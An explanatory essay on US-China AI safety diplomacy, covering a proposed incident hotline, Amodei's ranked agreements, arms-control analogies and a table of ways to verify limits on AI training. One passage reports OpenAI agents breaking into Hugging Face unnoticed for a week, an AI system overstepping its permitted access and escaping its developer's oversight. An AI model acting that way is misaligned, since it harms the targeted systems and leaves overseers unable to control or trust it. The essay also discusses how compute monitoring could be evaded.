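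The governments did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. But in mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

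Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November of that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scientists from both countries have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations.

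Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers far more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weak requirement, because even an officer who takes two seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system would meet it.

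A hotline is most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Beijing might have mistaken this for an American operation and retaliated. A call from Washington could have prevented retaliation, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' involvement until a week after the attack ended, so Washington would have had nothing to report until then.

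The warning would also have to be believable, because a government that had ordered the attack could use the hotline to claim it was an accident. Transcripts of what the agents did would be better evidence than a phone call, but they might reveal how the developer trains its models. A government may also stay silent because a warning can show rivals how far ahead it is, which is the reason Ding gives for laboratories staying silent.

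### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The third step of Amodei's September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. He ranked the possible agreements by how feasible they were, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Starting with the easiest, governments could:

1. ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or allowing users to do so;
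2. test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body;
3. set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.

The first is easiest because neither government has much to gain from letting its companies' customers build a biological weapon, and each would probably prevent this even if nobody checked. The argument is weaker for a state's own weapons programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

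The two governments have started to discuss something like the second agreement. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is easier than a commitment to use those practices.

Only the third would slow AI development. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage while potentially making AI much safer. That may be true for the United States, but China could find the offer unattractive because the United States would keep most of its advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predict that China will reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. A ceiling would suit China better,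 just as it would suit a company that is behind, but it would give the United States more reason to object.

The hotline bans nothing, so it falls short of even the first of these steps. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue also contains no commitment to slow AI development.

### Counting missiles and counting chips

Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while "preserving each country's deterrent". The first, SALT I in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Silos and missile submarines are large and take years to build, so each side could count the other's from satellites without sending inspectors. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

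However, the agreement didn't limit warheads, which satellites couldn't count. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, so a force of 1,000 missiles could go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without any new launchers. A cap on AI chips would have the same weakness, because better training methods let developers do more with the same chips.

Governments can see large data centres by satellite, and they can estimate how many advanced chips exist because very few companies make them. They can't count trained models this way because a model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks. An employee can also carry a better training method in their head, and a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

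Cold War arms limits could work despite some cheating because of deterrence. A country with 1,000 missiles would not have been defenceless if its rival had hidden an extra 50. With AI, one hidden project might be enough to win the race if its systems could rapidly improve themselves. The comparison with arms control therefore works better when AI progress is gradual, and works worst when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, which is the situation the speed limit is meant to prevent.

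Missiles also belonged to governments, whereas private companies own most American frontier AI. The US government could promise China a speed limit on AI development only if it could impose one on these companies, and the White House Accord they signed in September is voluntary.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to the first limit on missiles until nine years later. Amodei worries about what AI agents could do within six to twelve months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the conditions Anthropic set in June for a verified pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

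### How each side could check

In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" and thinks it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Some methods need little new technology, but they would reveal the least about what a developer is doing.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How close it is to use |
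|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data centres from outside | Large sites and their power supply | What the chips are doing; small or disguised sites | Usable now |
| Reports from chips | Large training runs; rough location of chips | Chips without the feature; tampering | Needs hardware or software both sides trust |
| Inspections | Number of chips; false records of training | Undeclared sites | Long used for weapons, but not for AI |
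| Whistleblowers | Secret projects; false descriptions of their purpose | Projects whose staff stay silent | Possible now, but unreliable |

Data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can detect the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a developer might spread the chips over 20 ordinary-looking sites using 7 megawatts each and connect them with fast cables, though the chips would then work somewhat less efficiently.

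Chips could also report their own activity. Each would record its processing load and how much data it exchanged with other chips, then sign the record with a key built into the hardware. A large training run would show up as thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks. Response times could also give evidence of a chip's location. If a chip responds to a signal within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender, because light can travel only 3,000 kilometres, there and back, in that time.

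Neither government would want the other to control the hardware that produces the reports. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. The US government would have similar doubts about reports from chips designed in China. Existing and smuggled chips would also need to be checked in some other way.

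Inspectors could count the chips at a site and check how they had been used. The developer would record each stage of training, and the inspectors would rerun a random sample of stages to see whether they got the same results. If 2 per cent of the records were false and the inspectors reran 100 stages, they would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one false record. But they couldn't check sites they didn't know existed, and each country would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. Embedding evaluators at American companies provides some practice for such inspections, but China is unlikely to rely on an American team such as METR.

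Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding a secret site. If 500 people worked on a forbidden project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, somebody would almost certainly report it. But their chances aren't independent, because governments choose loyal staff and punish disclosure. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

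Several weak methods may still be enough when combined. In the earlier example of a joint pause, the evaluators needed at least an 11 per cent chance of discovering a violation each month. Four independent methods, each with a 3 per cent chance a month, would have a combined chance of 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5 per cent. This would be enough only if discovery led to a response that removed the benefit of cheating. If the secret project could finish within a few months and leave its owner far ahead, discovery might come too late.

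### A treaty, a limited deal or none

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president Nate Soares found the employees' statement too mild, wants an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Its case depends on how likely disaster is. A country that expected the race to build superintelligence to kill its own population would gain nothing by winning, so it should accept a treaty even if compliance could not be verified perfectly. Governments that think the danger is small have much less reason to sign.

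Others would start by discussing the pace of AI development. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged both governments to share their concerns about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate its pace, though it did not expect a treaty. The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. Even a government that opposes slowing down now has reason to prepare early, because it can't negotiate a verifiable limit in an emergency without a way to verify it.

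Amodei wants safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and equipment the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. If the controls preserve a larger American lead, the United States can slow down for longer without losing it.

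But controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to agree. Suppose China loses 20 a year from the controls, would lose 15 from a speed limit, and sees no benefit to its own safety from the limit. It would accept the limit in exchange for lifting the controls, since it would gain 5, but if the controls stayed, accepting would only lose it 15. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat works only if the United States would hold back once China agreed, so this policy differs from keeping the controls regardless. Lifting the controls would also help Chinese developers go faster, unless the deal limited how they used the new chips.

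Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The argument depends on enforcement, but no court can order either country to stop training a model. Each would have to enforce the deal itself, for example by returning to the race or cutting off trade.

Opponents fear that any restraint would give China the lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. One serious version of this argument is that China would be harder to check than the United States. American companies face journalists, lawsuits and employees who speak publicly, so the United States might keep a poorly verified agreement while China broke it. That is a good reason to reject an agreement that relies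 on goodwill, but a weaker objection to the hotline or to a ban on helping terrorists make weapons, because neither requires the United States to give up its lead.

### Views from China

Xi supports cooperation, but his position doesn't include slowing down. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", prevent the misuse of AI together and keep it under human control. The commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (China Economic Net, 2026) makes the economic complaint more explicit, arguing that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and hold back AI in both countries. It also says the dialogue should improve risk assessment and the handling of sudden dangers, which is close to what Bessent described.

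The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter observed that China had favoured broad multilateral cooperation, including ethical guidelines, while the new arrangement seemed closer to the narrow American approach of safety and early warnings. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. He added that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Wu and Feng, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, 2026).

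Some outside China agree that two countries are not enough. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should work with the UN to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give more of the people at risk a say, but it would also add many more parties to a negotiation in which the United States and China have yet to agree on what counts as an incident.

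Chinese experts have been cautiously positive. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management could make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

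China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks the position may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the planned exchange of testing methods could matter more than its modest terms suggest, because the companies might find that evidence through those tests.
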